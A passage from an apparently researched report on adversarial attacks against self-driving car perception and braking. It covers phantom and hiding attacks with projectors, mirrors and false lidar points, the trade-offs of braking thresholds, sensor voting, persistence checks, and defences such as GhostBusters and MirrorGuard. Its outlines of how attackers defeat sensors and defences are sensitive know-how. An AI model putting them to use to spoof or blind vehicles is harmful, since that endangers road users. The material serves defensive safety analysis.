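If an attacker has a 50% chance on each of five opportunities, hiding an object succeeds about 3% of the time and injecting one about 97%. Wang and colleagues prove that, when the chances on each opportunity are equal, injection is always at least as easy as hiding on a car with this kind of memory. They applied the same reasoning to measured success rates for one published method and got 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for injection. Against detectors that the attacker had not used to design the attack, the rates were 12.4% and 64.2%.

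Two opportunities are enough to change the best threshold in the worked example, if its probabilities apply to each one separately:

| Threshold | Injection works at least once | Hiding works both times | Harm from injection | Harm from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.0025 | 0.99 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.0064 | 0.96 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.0225 | 0.84 | 0.225 |

Injection now does more harm across the whole range, so a threshold of 0.5 is best. Choosing 0.3 based on attacks on single images would ignore what the car does with its detections afterwards. Remembering an object's location makes more sense for a sign than for a pedestrian, who may have walked away, so this effect is probably weaker for phantom people.

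### Ordinary errors and rare attacks

The calculation so far treats every encounter as an attack. Most of a car's errors happen without an attacker, and a very low threshold makes many of these errors more common. Feifel and colleagues looked for a threshold at which a detector would miss no clearly visible pedestrian within about 22 metres. Even at a threshold of 0.01, seven of their 44 detectors missed at least one such pedestrian. Among the detectors they compared, the one with the fewest ghost detections at its safest threshold produced 0.48 per image.

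To include ordinary errors, let L(t) be their average harm per encounter, W(t) the worst harm from an attack, and a the share of encounters that are attacks. The total to minimise is

(1 − a) × L(t) + a × W(t).

This is the expected-cost rule for accidental errors when a is zero and the minimax rule when a is one. The next table adds invented figures for ordinary harms to the original example, in which the car has no memory.

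| Threshold | Ordinary harm per 1,000 encounters | Total if 1 encounter in 10,000 is an attack | Total if 1 encounter in 100 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 16.0 |

If one encounter in 10,000 is an attack, the car should use a threshold of 0.5, which is the best in ordinary traffic but the worst of the three against an attacker. When attacks exceed about one encounter in 700, 0.3 becomes the best threshold. At that rate, the total harm that the lower threshold prevents, at 0.7 units per attack, equals the total harm that it adds, at 0.001 units per ordinary encounter.

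Attacks are probably far rarer than that across a whole fleet, which favours setting the threshold for ordinary traffic. But if a hacked screen shows a phantom to every passing car, nearly every encounter on that stretch of road is an attack. A threshold that suits the city as a whole can be badly wrong there until somebody switches off the screen.

The value of a is also hard to measure, because phantoms may appear in the records as ordinary false positives. This would make attacks look rarer than they are and the detector look less accurate in ordinary traffic than it is. An engineer might respond by raising the braking threshold for all traffic, which would put more real pedestrians at risk.

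### What attacks cost and what attackers want

An attacker may settle for the less harmful attack if it is much easier. Suppose that injection takes no effort, that hiding takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm, and that the attacker subtracts effort from harm before choosing. At a threshold of 0.5, hiding is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 to the attacker and injection is worth 0.6. The attacker therefore injects a phantom and does 0.6 units of harm, less than at either lower threshold. The best threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.5.

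This advantage can disappear. If the cost of hiding drops below 0.9, perhaps because somebody publishes an easier method, the attacker switches to hiding and the harm at a threshold of 0.5 jumps from 0.6 to 1.5. A threshold of 0.3 gives a worst harm of 0.8 whatever the attacks cost, so it is safer for a manufacturer that cannot keep checking attackers' costs.

The evidence does not support a general rule about whether hiding a real object or creating a phantom is easier. Yahia and colleagues used the same mirrors for both, while Sato and colleagues demonstrated laser hiding at a higher speed than laser injection. For a camera, hiding a person with a patch may be harder than creating a phantom, which needs no pedestrian. The patch has to be on the person who will be hit, so the attacker needs a victim who wears it and steps in front of the right car.

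Attackers can also differ in what they want. The activists who put cones on robotaxis wanted to stop them, and hiding a pedestrian would not have helped. An attacker with a projector and the same goal would use only phantoms. If all attackers were like this, the best threshold would be 0.5, the highest in the example. If more than 78% of attackers want disruption and the rest want to do the most harm, 0.5 is still better than 0.3.

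That calculation assumes that a stop does equal harm whoever causes it. But a prankster or protester who only wants disruption has no reason to wait until a truck is following closely, so their stops might do only a hundredth as much harm as those of an attacker who wants to injure someone. The higher threshold would then be better only if fewer than about one attacker in 350 had that aim, so even a small minority can determine which threshold is better.

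### Opponents who respond to the setting

The threshold itself may also affect how common attackers are. A car that stops for any crude picture will attract people who enjoy stopping cars. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, studied the same problem in fraud-detection software. A company can estimate how common fraud is and set its software accordingly, but this assumes that fraudsters will not react. A game-theoretic approach accounts for their reaction.

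According to *Configuration of Detection Software*, the game-theoretic approach usually costs companies less than the simpler one, because the simpler one often makes the software too strict or too lenient. The simpler approach does as well or better when the two approaches give similar settings and both sides move at the same time. It also needs only an estimate of how common fraud is, while the game-theoretic approach requires knowing what fraudsters stand to gain and lose. *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2003) had made the same argument about software that detects hackers.

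van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, describe the fraud model in full and correct its solution. The company chooses a detection rate P_D together with the false-alarm rate that comes with it, and decides how often to investigate. An investigation has a cost, and so does a fraud that goes undetected. A user gains μ from fraud but pays a penalty β if caught. If the company investigates every alarm and nothing else, a user who commits fraud can expect

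μ − P_D × β.

When the company moves first, the solution is a detection rate of μ / β, which leaves the user indifferent between fraud and honesty. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 10, catching 20% of frauds is enough. In equilibrium, the user commits no fraud. Van Binsbergen and Marx show that the slightly stronger deterrent in the original analysis cannot be an equilibrium, because the company could always save more by weakening it a little.

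This deterrent would fail on a road because nobody catches the person with the projector when a car recognises a phantom and drives on. If β is smaller than μ, the required detection rate is above 100%, and no threshold can deter the attack. A car may also have to brake within a second or two, without the time a company has to investigate an alarm. An attacker on the road can exploit either error, while a fraudster benefits only when the software misses something.

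Another argument by van Binsbergen and Marx applies better to braking thresholds. If one side moves first and the other sees the move, the first side needs no special theory, because it can predict the other side's best response to each option and choose accordingly. A manufacturer that ships one threshold in thousands of cars is in this position, because an attacker can buy a car and test it. The minimax table uses the same method, listing the attacker's best response to each threshold.

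However, people do not always carry out their best response. *A game-theory approach to configuration of detection software with decision errors* (Gao, Zhong and Mei, 2013) extends the fraud model to companies and users who may not act as they decided. A road attacker might misjudge the distance or light the phantom badly, which would lower the measured success rate of attacks without making the car safer against a more skilled attacker.

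### Drawing the threshold at random

If an attacker can learn a fixed threshold, a car could pick a new one at random for each encounter. Workplace inspections are an example of why this can make sense. An employer that always inspects wastes money because workers never shirk, but if it never inspects, they always shirk. In van Binsbergen and Marx's example, the only stable outcome is for the employer to inspect at random, just often enough that workers gain nothing by shirking.

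Random thresholds do not help in the original worked example. Suppose that the car uses 0.2 in 69% of encounters and 0.5 in the other 31%, and that the attacker knows these percentages but not the current draw. The average harm from injection is

0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.6 = 0.81,

and the average harm from hiding is

0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 1.5 = 0.81.

A fixed threshold of 0.3 does slightly better, with a worst harm of 0.80. If 0.3 instead had I = 0.85 and H = 0.085, its worst harm would be 0.85, and drawing at random between 0.2 and 0.5 would be better. Randomising helps when averaging the harms of two thresholds gives a lower worst case than any single threshold does. This can happen if many phantoms have almost the same score, so that a threshold just below that score stops none of them and one just above it stops them all.

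A random threshold can also make an attack harder. In the mirror experiment, an attacker who knew that the threshold was 60% would need only four tiles, which gave a confidence of 65%. If the threshold might be anywhere up to 80%, even six tiles, which gave 74%, would sometimes fail.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) shows when and how a defender should randomise. The defender observes someone's behaviour and labels the person an attacker or a normal user. The attacker chooses among attacks with different rewards and loses a fixed amount if caught. Normal users behave according to a distribution that both sides know, and the defender is penalised for false alarms.

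They find that in most cases of interest the defender has to randomise, since the attacker could avoid any fixed rule or the defender could catch any fixed attack. The defender can randomise among simple rules that each raise an alarm when the observed behaviour would be worth at least a certain amount to an attacker. The chance of an alarm should rise with the attacker's reward just fast enough to cancel the extra gain. If an attacker loses 4 when caught, the defender should catch an attack worth 3 with a probability 25 percentage points higher than one worth 2, because the extra risk lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 4 × 0.25 = 1. The attacker largely imitates normal users, but only in the behaviours that bring the highest rewards.

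For a car, this would mean requiring the strongest evidence of an object before braking in places where a false stop would help an attacker most, such as a fast road with a truck close behind. The idea has some appeal because pedestrians are rare there, but the car would be more likely to fail to brake for a person who really was standing on that road, and an attacker could exploit that.

Several of the model's assumptions also fail on a road:

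| Assumption in the model | Situation on the road |
|---|---|
| The attacker keeps the reward even when caught | A phantom that the car ignores achieves nothing |
| Being caught costs the attacker a fixed amount, and the defender gains as much | The person with the projector usually loses nothing |
| Each false alarm costs the same | Mistaking a pedestrian for a phantom may cause anything from a near miss to a death |
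| Both sides know how normal users behave | Detector scores for real pedestrians change with weather and place |
| There is one type of attacker | Some attackers want disruption and others want to injure |
| The attacker tries only to avoid an alarm | An attacker may also hide a real person |

Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They exclude ordinary spam filtering, for example, because spam earns its sender nothing if the filter catches it. A phantom likewise gains the attacker nothing if the car ignores it. They also say that two or more types of attacker would change the game significantly.

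Their defender's expected result is no worse than in equilibrium, whatever the attacker does. That guarantee would be attractive in a car, but it applies only to the average across encounters. In the example with 0.2 and 0.5, the car uses the higher threshold in 31% of encounters, and it may then hit a pedestrian it would have braked for at 0.2. The manufacturer would have to explain to an investigator and the victim's family that the car had randomly drawn the less cautious setting. Tests would also be harder to interpret, because the same car could pass a scenario one day and fail it the next.

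An attacker with a roadside screen can also wait for a car with a low enough threshold. If a phantom exceeds the random threshold in 30% of cars, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the next ten cars will stop. Drawing a new threshold for every camera frame would be even worse. If one frame above the threshold triggers braking, a phantom with a 30% chance per frame has a 99.9% chance of triggering it within 20 frames, or about one second. The car would therefore have to keep the same threshold for the whole encounter.

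No published work appears to test random thresholds for vehicle braking. A manufacturer could make them easier to justify by drawing only from thresholds that are each safe enough for real pedestrians, but that would remove most of the benefit. If 0.2 were the highest acceptable threshold in the worked example, phantoms would succeed at least 90% of the time whichever threshold the car drew.

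## Can the car check that an object is real before it has to brake?

Raising the braking threshold makes the car brake for fewer phantoms but miss more real objects, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both errors, the car needs more information about the object, which it can get by using a second sensor, observing the object for longer, or examining details such as lighting and depth. Each check takes time and sometimes rejects a real pedestrian.

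### When two sensors have to agree

Suppose a camera reports 2% of harmless objects as pedestrians and misses 5% of real pedestrians. A radar reports 4% of harmless objects as pedestrians and misses 30% of real ones. If their errors are independent, the car's error rates depend on how it combines the two sensors' reports.

| Rule | Harmless objects reported | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 2% | 5% |
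| Radar alone | 4% | 30% |
| Both must report | 0.08% | 33.5% |
| Either is enough | 5.9% | 1.5% |

If both sensors must detect an object, a false positive occurs only when both are wrong, so their false positive rates multiply (0.02 × 0.04 = 0.0008). But the car then detects a pedestrian only if neither sensor misses, which happens in 66.5% of cases (0.95 × 0.70). If one sensor is enough, the miss rates multiply instead, and the false positive rate is nearly the sum of the two sensors' rates.

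With a third sensor, the car can reduce both errors. If three independent sensors each report 2% of harmless objects and miss 10% of pedestrians, requiring at least two of them to report an object before the car brakes lowers these rates to 0.12% and 2.8%.

Such calculations fail when something like fog affects several sensors at once. They also fail against an attacker, who causes errors on purpose. In that case, it is more useful to count how many sensors the attacker has to deceive.

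### The n + 1 count

Suppose that a car has n sensors and accepts an object when at least k of them report it. To inject a phantom, an attacker has to fool k sensors. To hide an object that all n can detect, the attacker has to leave no more than k − 1 sensors reporting it, which means blinding

n − (k − 1) = n − k + 1.

Adding the two requirements gives

k + (n − k + 1) = n + 1.

The total does not depend on k. For a car with three sensors, the options are:

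| Sensors that must report | Sensors to fool for a phantom | Sensors to blind to hide an object |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 |

A stricter vote therefore makes phantoms harder to create but real people easier to hide, much as a higher braking threshold does. Only another independent sensor raises the total number of sensors an attacker must defeat across the two attacks, and the designer decides which error the added sensor protects against. With two sensors, that total is three, so the car cannot require an attacker to defeat two sensors for each attack, which would take a total of four.

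The count treats all sensors as equally hard to deceive, but an attacker will choose the easiest ones. It also treats eight cameras as eight separate sensors, although they may all detect the same projected pedestrian and so give no more protection against that attack than one camera would.

### What breaks the count

A coordinated attack can fool several sensors at once. In the edited recordings that Khan and Hasan tested, matching false evidence for camera and lidar produced a detection in 85.5% of scenes, and those two sensors would be enough to satisfy a rule that two of three must agree.

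The frustum attack needs to deceive only the lidar, because the system treats the camera's correct detection of a real car as evidence for the phantom. Hallyburton and colleagues found that fewer than 20 false lidar points were enough on average for nearly all the systems they tested. The attack can also make the system lose the real car. For cars 35 metres away, well-chosen false points did this about half the time in every system but one. Requiring the sensors to agree on distance as well as direction should help if the automated vehicle also has radar, which measures distance independently.

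A vote among sensors is also less reliable when one of them often reports objects that aren't there. Simple lidar phantoms, placed without regard to the camera image, succeeded less than about 5% of the time against most of the camera-lidar systems in the same study. The exception was EPNET, and nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

Some sensors cannot detect the object even without an attack. If s of them cannot, the attacker has to blind only n − s − k + 1 more to hide the object. For example, if the radar misses a pedestrian under a two-of-three rule, the attacker can hide that pedestrian by blinding either the camera or the lidar. Under a three-of-three rule, the car misses the pedestrian even without an attack. The camera may be the only sensor that can check the wording of a road sign.

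### A radar target and a strip of camera image

Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, built an AEB system that requires radar and camera to agree, and tested it on a golf cart. The radar must first track an object through three consecutive updates. The software then crops the part of the camera image where the object should be and counts the pixels that lie on an edge, meaning a sharp change in brightness. If at least 2.5% of the cropped pixels lie on an edge, the software accepts the object as real. The system then brakes if the object is 3 to 25 metres away and the time to collision is below 3.5 seconds.

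The camera check takes only 0.121 milliseconds on a laptop because it does not try to recognise the object. To measure its accuracy, one of the researchers labelled 317 crops, of which 159 contained an obstacle and 158 did not. The check accepted 158 of the 159 obstacles, a recall of 0.994. It also accepted 80 of the crops without an obstacle, so its precision, the share of accepted crops that contained an obstacle, was only 0.664.

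The published rates for other thresholds show how quickly a stricter check starts to reject real obstacles:

| Edge pixels required | Obstacles rejected | Crops without an obstacle accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 91% | 0.526 |
| 2.5% (deployed) | 0.6% | 51% | 0.664 |
| 5% | 18% | 17% | 0.829 |
| 8% | 18% | 15% | 0.844 |
| 15% | 53% | 3% | 0.937 |

At the deployed threshold, the check rejected 78 false targets and one real obstacle. If every accepted false target caused a false stop and every rejected obstacle were missed, the check would be worthwhile only if a miss were less than 78 times as bad as a false stop. Cruise's injury record suggested that missing a pedestrian is about 1,900 times as bad. Raising the threshold to 8% would reject 56 more false targets but also 28 more obstacles, or two false targets per obstacle. The ratio of false targets to obstacles may differ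 in ordinary traffic, because the researchers selected crops to cover a range of edge densities.

In low light, precision fell to 0.269, apparently because the evening sample contained few real obstacles. The figures imply that only 14 of the 92 evening crops contained an obstacle, compared with 145 of the 225 daytime crops. Akula and colleagues instead attribute the drop to extra edges from street lighting and reflective surfaces, but the check was about as poor at rejecting false targets by day. It accepted 42 of the 80 empty daytime crops (53%) and 38 of the 78 empty evening crops (49%). The perfect recall in low light is weak evidence because it rests on only 14 obstacles.

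The complete system braked in all 33 staged tests with a threat, at 20 to 30 km/h. It also braked in all three tests without a threat, most of which used objects beside the vehicle's path. The researchers expect a stricter edge threshold to reduce such stops, but a real box beside the path also has edges, so avoiding a stop for it depends on judging the path correctly.

The paper does not test the system against an attacker. A projected pedestrian should not trigger the system, because the radar has to detect something first. But an attacker who can create a false radar target may not need to attack the camera, since about half the empty crops passed the check. Someone trying to hide a real obstacle could give it a smooth, plain surface. One rejected crop in the paper shows a corrugated metal sheet 10.7 metres ahead, and edges made up only 0.3% of its pixels.

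### Waiting for the object to persist

A persistence check requires a detection to last for a set time or number of frames before the car acts on it. It works well against faults that appear only briefly. In simulations reported in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a three-frame rule cut false emergency stops by 63.7%.

The wait uses up braking distance. The Tesla in the projector tests detected every stop sign that lasted longer than 0.416 seconds. A car that waited that long before braking would travel another 5.8 metres at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s × 0.416 s). If it could otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian by braking at 7 m/s², it would now hit that person at

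√(2 × 7 × 5.8) = 9 m/s, or about 32 km/h.

The wait does no harm if the car detects the pedestrian early enough to finish the check before it has to brake. The emergency brake in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* scans ten times a second and usually requires two or three consecutive scans before it brakes. It failed to brake in only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions when the obstacle was a car ahead that it had tracked from the start, but in about 24% when a small target suddenly crossed its path. The crossing target was also narrower and harder to track, so the wait does not explain the whole difference.

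Even when this system did brake for a crossing target, it issued the command an average of only 0.35 seconds before the impact would have occurred, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to start responding. Many of these commands may therefore have made a collision less severe without preventing it. The system skips the wait if an object is already very close and blocks enough of the path, but a pedestrian may be too narrow to block enough of it.

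Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was an extreme version of the same idea, and a car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres in that time. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not the delay.

A persistence check does little against an attacker who can keep the phantom in place. The stop sign in the advertisement lasted 0.5 seconds, so a 0.416-second wait would not have rejected it. A 0.6-second wait would have, but the attacker could then show the sign for 0.7 seconds. A longer display gives a human driver more chance to notice it, but that doesn't help a driverless car. A mirror or painted picture stays in place however long the car waits.

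Tracking over time has the same weakness. Hallyburton and colleagues injected false lidar points ten times over two seconds, moving them so that a car 35 metres away appeared to accelerate towards the vehicle. The tracker's statistical test for rejecting implausible jumps accepted eight of the ten false detections because the points moved smoothly, as a real car would. The tracker then predicted a collision in just over one second.

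A persistence check introduces the risk that a flickering detection never lasts long enough to trigger the brakes. The corridor-based system resets its count to zero after any scan that fails its test. If a detector has a 0.7 probability of finding a real pedestrian in each frame, independently of the other frames, it needs 6.4 frames on average to find the pedestrian three times in a row. With a probability of 0.5, it needs 14. At ten frames a second, 14 frames take 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres. An attacker who could erase the pedestrian from every third frame would prevent the detector from ever getting three in a row.

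A more tolerant rule could require a detection in any three of the last five frames. The n + 1 count then applies to frames instead of sensors. To hide a pedestrian, an attacker has to erase the pedestrian from three of every five frames, while a phantom still has to appear in three. The car also brakes just as quickly for a pedestrian it detects in every frame. But accidental false positives become more common. If each frame has an independent 10% chance of a false detection, the chance of one in all three of any given three frames is 0.1%, while the chance of one in at least three of any given five is 0.86%.

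### GhostBusters: light, context, surface and depth

The group behind the Tesla experiments designed its countermeasure, GhostBusters, to need only the camera. When a detector finds a road sign, GhostBusters crops the image around it and passes different versions to four small neural networks:

- The light model receives the brightness of each pixel. A projected sign often emits more light than a real one reflects.
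- The context model receives the surroundings with the sign itself masked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there. A signpost is plausible, the sky is not.
- The surface model receives the sign in full colour and looks for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through the projection.
- The depth model receives the apparent motion of each part of the scene between frames. As the car moves, nearby things shift more than distant ones, while a picture on a wall shifts with the wall.

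A fifth network combines the four models' outputs to classify the object as real or fake. Those outputs conflicted on 90% of the images, so requiring all four to match would have left most cases undecided.

Nassi and colleagues trained the networks on real signs, filmed while driving through a city at night, and on phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. On test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6% at the same setting. Nassi and colleagues use "false positive" for a real sign misclassified as a phantom, which for the car would be a false negative because it would miss a real sign. GhostBusters takes about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a graphics processor, but the depth model has to wait for a second frame.

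The zero should be treated with some caution, because the group set the decision threshold to achieve it. Even if all 5,108 test images, which included the phantoms, had shown real signs, zero errors would be consistent with a true error rate as high as one in 1,700. The test also provides little evidence about pedestrians or screens, because the phantoms were projected road signs.

A version for pedestrians might get more from the depth model. A real person stands out from the background, whereas a real sign is almost as flat as its picture, so the model should have more depth to detect. Context would be less reliable, because a stop sign in the middle of a lane is suspicious but a child there could easily be real, and the car would have to brake.

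The group tested GhostBusters against attackers who knew how it worked, using eight published methods for altering an image to fool a neural network. The combined system kept its accuracy better than any of the four models alone, by more than 50% on average. An attacker would find it hard to fool all four at once, because a smooth wall that hides the texture problem may be an odd place for a sign. These attacks all tried to make a phantom pass as real. The group does not report the opposite attack, in which somebody shines a bright light or projects a brick pattern onto a real sign so that GhostBusters rejects it. GhostBusters could also reject a real pedestrian who happened to walk in front of a projector.

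### Removing a mirror's phantom from the lidar data

GhostBusters cannot help with a mirror phantom, which exists only in the lidar data. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes such phantoms before any detector or planner receives the data. Three members of the group also worked on the original mirror attack.

MirrorGuard searches each scan for large, flat, nearly vertical surfaces and for points that appear to lie behind them. A mirror is opaque, so the laser cannot have passed through it, and a point that appears beyond it on the same beam must be a reflection. The filter also checks brightness, because the light loses energy each time it bounces off the mirror, once on the way out and once on the way back. In the real recordings, the phantoms were only 14% to 17% as bright as their background at the same distance. If the evidence persists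 over several scans, usually at least four, MirrorGuard removes the phantom's points.

On nine recordings of the original attack with a real vehicle, the filter removed 96.31% of the phantom's points, and 98.30% of the points it removed belonged to phantoms. It wrongly removed 483 of the 22.9 million other points. A detector found 3,296 real objects in the unfiltered data and 3,275 after filtering, a loss of about 0.6%.

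To measure how the filter affects driving, Bouferroum and colleagues connected it to Autoware in the CARLA simulator. Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without MirrorGuard, ten at each of two mirror angles, and in none with it. In further drives with another car following, that car hit the Autoware vehicle in all five runs without the filter and in none with it. The stops were brief, with a median of 0.88 seconds at one of the angles, but the simulated driver behind took 1.75 seconds to react.

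MirrorGuard forwards about 95% of a real scan at once, but holds back points in the direction of a suspected mirror until it has collected enough evidence to decide about them. In the simulated drives, the held points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rest. A car travels 4.1 metres in 0.73 seconds at 20 km/h and 6.1 metres at 30 km/h.

This delay is a new risk, because it should also affect a real person who walks between the car and a suspected mirror. An attacker might put up a shiny board just to cause the delay. The delay also seems long for what it achieves. Without the hold, the suspicious points would arrive one scan period (0.1 seconds) after their scan, and MirrorGuard would still remove 94.92% of the phantom's points on the real recordings. A manufacturer might well accept the slightly lower removal rate to get lidar data on pedestrians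 sooner.

Of the checks described here, MirrorGuard was tested most thoroughly against an informed attacker. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the complete design and every setting, and tried two strategies. The first made the phantom about twice as bright as in the recordings, to defeat the darkness test. The share of points removed fell to 89.30% on the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation, but Autoware still did not stop in any of ten drives. For even brighter phantoms, the researchers switched off the darkness test and relied on geometry and persistence. At about 3.6 times the recorded brightness, Autoware again did not stop in any of ten drives.

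The second strategy was to place the phantom beside a real object so that the filter would remove both. At worst, MirrorGuard removed 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's. A pedestrian should usually remain detectable after that loss, though the margin is smaller at a distance, where a person returns few points.

The filter covers only flat, stationary mirrors that add an object. Bouferroum and colleagues left out bad weather and the use of mirrors to hide objects. They call for a dedicated test with glass buildings and wet roads, which produce reflections without an attacker. At 35 km/h, MirrorGuard missed the phantom in one of five simulated drives at each of two angles, because the phantom appeared in only three scans. Autoware's tracker also barely registered phantoms that brief.

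MirrorGuard relies on physical rules instead of training examples, which helps when the attacker changes the arrangement. For comparison, the researchers trained five machine-learning detectors on the same recordings. The best removed 98.38% of the phantom's points on average when its training data included the mirror angle used in the test. It removed only 50.0% at angles outside the range of that data. GhostBusters could have a similar weakness with surfaces or projectors unlike those in its training images.

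### When a real pedestrian fails the check

An attacker can use CARLO, an earlier geometric defence against lidar phantoms, to hide a real car without erasing any of its lidar points. CARLO treats a detected object as false if many laser beams seem to pass through it, since they could not pass through a solid car. Hallyburton and colleagues placed false points behind real cars, so that the beams seemed to have gone through them. With up to 200 points in no particular pattern, they made CARLO reject about 40% of real cars at 50 metres.

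Shadow-Catcher, another defence, examines the empty region that a solid object should leave behind it in the lidar data. In the same study, it rejected between 64% and 97% of valid objects, depending on the detector. Its developers had reported much better results, but Hallyburton and colleagues found that the developers had tuned the system on the test data and used the true positions of objects, whereas a car has only a detector's imperfect estimates of those positions.

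The harm from such mistakes depends on what the car does with a failed check. If it ignores the object, every mistake becomes a missed detection. It could instead use the result to update the probability that the object is real. Suppose a check catches 99.4% of phantoms and wrongly rejects one real pedestrian in 1,000. When an object fails, the odds that it is real fall by a factor of 0.994 / 0.001 = 994. If the detector's probability of a pedestrian was 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the updated probability is about 0.9%. The car should then drive on if its threshold for braking is 1%, but should still brake if it uses the threshold of about 0.05% that follows from Cruise's injury record.

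An attacker who can make real pedestrians fail the check weakens this evidence much further. If 40% of real pedestrians fail, as the cars did with CARLO, a failed check reduces the odds of a pedestrian by a factor of only about 2.5 (0.994 / 0.4). The probability falls from 90% to 78%, so the car should still brake at either threshold.

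## Can gentler braking reduce the cost of both errors?

Checking whether an object is real takes time, but a car can slow down while it checks. A car with graded braking slows mildly on weak evidence of a pedestrian and speeds up again if the evidence fades. It brakes hard only when the evidence is strong or when waiting longer would leave too little distance to stop.

### Half a second at 50 km/h

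At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 12.1 metres. Suppose its camera detects a possible pedestrian and that a check, such as waiting to see whether the detection persists, takes 0.5 seconds. If the car holds its speed during the check, it travels 7 metres before it starts to brake and needs 19.0 metres in total to stop. If it brakes at 2 m/s² during the check, it slows to 12.9 m/s by the end of the check and needs 17.1 metres in total.

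| Braking during the check | Total stopping distance | Speed lost if the object is a phantom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 m | 0 |
| 2 m/s² | 17.1 m | 1 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 15.3 m | 2 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 12.1 m | 4 m/s |

These figures leave out the time brakes take to build up force. If a real pedestrian is 17.1 metres ahead, the car that slowed to 12.9 m/s stops just in time, while the car that held its speed hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h. But mild braking recovers only 1.9 of the 7 metres lost to the check, so a faster check would still help.

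If the object is a phantom, the car loses 1 m/s. A driver behind who took 1.5 seconds to react would get about 1.25 metres closer, a small part of even a one-second gap (13.9 metres). For comparison, *How Do Human-Driven Vehicles Avoid Pedestrians in Interactive Environments?* describes a driver who slowed from 25 to 5 km/h when a pedestrian appeared from behind a parked vehicle. The study classes that braking, which averaged 3.08 m/s², as severe.

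Mild braking also helps if an attacker makes a real pedestrian hard to detect. If the evidence stays too weak for a hard stop, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² from 30 metres away hits the pedestrian at 31 km/h instead of 50, with 62% less energy. Mild braking doesn't help if the attack removes the evidence altogether, because the car never slows down.

### How weak can the evidence be?

The expected-cost rule can include a mild slowdown as a third option. Suppose that a false hard stop does 1 unit of harm and a missed pedestrian 99, so that the threshold for a hard stop is 1%. Suppose also that a false slowdown does 0.02 units of harm, and that slowing down prevents a fifth of the harm to a real pedestrian, or 19.8 units. Slowing down is then better than driving on if

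p > 0.02 / (0.02 + 19.8) = 0.1%.

If the slowdown prevented only a hundredth of the harm to a pedestrian, the threshold would be 2%, higher than for a hard stop. Gentle braking therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence only if it reduces the harm from a false alarm by a larger factor than it reduces the benefit to a real pedestrian.

The car also has to decide when to stop checking and brake hard. Let D be the extra harm to a real pedestrian if the car finishes the check first, and assume that the check always gives the right answer. Braking hard at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1. Slowing down and checking costs (1 − p) × 0.02 + p × D. Braking hard at once is better if

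p > 0.98 / (0.98 + D).

Far from the object, finishing the check adds no harm (D is zero), so the car should always finish it. If D is 9.9 units, the car should brake hard whenever the probability that the object is real exceeds 9%. If D is 49.5 units, that threshold drops to 1.9%. The car therefore needs less evidence to brake hard as it gets closer, which a single braking threshold cannot allow for.

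### Mobileye's preventive brake

Three researchers at Mobileye, which made the camera device in the phantom experiments, proposed a system of this kind, called automatic preventive braking, in *Vision Zero* (2018). AEB typically waits until the time to collision is down to one or two seconds. The researchers point out that this allows very small gaps. If a car travelling at 10 m/s is 3 centimetres behind one travelling at 9.99 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds, so AEB would not brake.

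Their system instead calculates the shortest gap at which the car behind could brake gently and still stop without hitting the car ahead if that car suddenly braked. When the actual gap falls below that distance, the system starts to brake, increasing the force at a limited rate. It stops braking when the gap is safe again or the driver switches it off.

*Vision Zero* gives formulas for this jerk-limited braking but no recommended values. If the deceleration rises by 4 m/s² every second up to a maximum of 8 m/s², a car at 13.9 m/s takes 24.6 metres to stop, about twice the distance it would need if it braked fully at once. It loses only 0.5 m/s in the first half second, so braking for a phantom that disappears by then does little harm.

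Unlike AEB, a bounded-jerk brake doesn't jolt the driver or surprise the car behind, so manufacturers could lower its threshold so that it responds to weaker evidence, and use it at higher speeds. But it has to start braking from farther away, where an object covers fewer pixels. Detecting objects at that distance will cause some of the extra false alarms that the gentler brake can tolerate.

The researchers estimate that their system would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, compared with 64% of front-to-rear crashes with injuries for existing warning and braking systems. The 99% comes from assuming that the system fails in no more than one dangerous situation in 100, not from test results. The proof that the car never hits the vehicle ahead assumes that the sensors detect that vehicle, and it does not cover pedestrians.

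Mobileye has a commercial interest in the idea, which would make its products useful in more situations. Mobileye (2026) estimated in January that it would eventually deliver more than 19 million of its newer Surround driver-assistance systems. There appear to be no published crash data on how Mobileye's preventive brake performs in production cars.

### Mild braking in production cars

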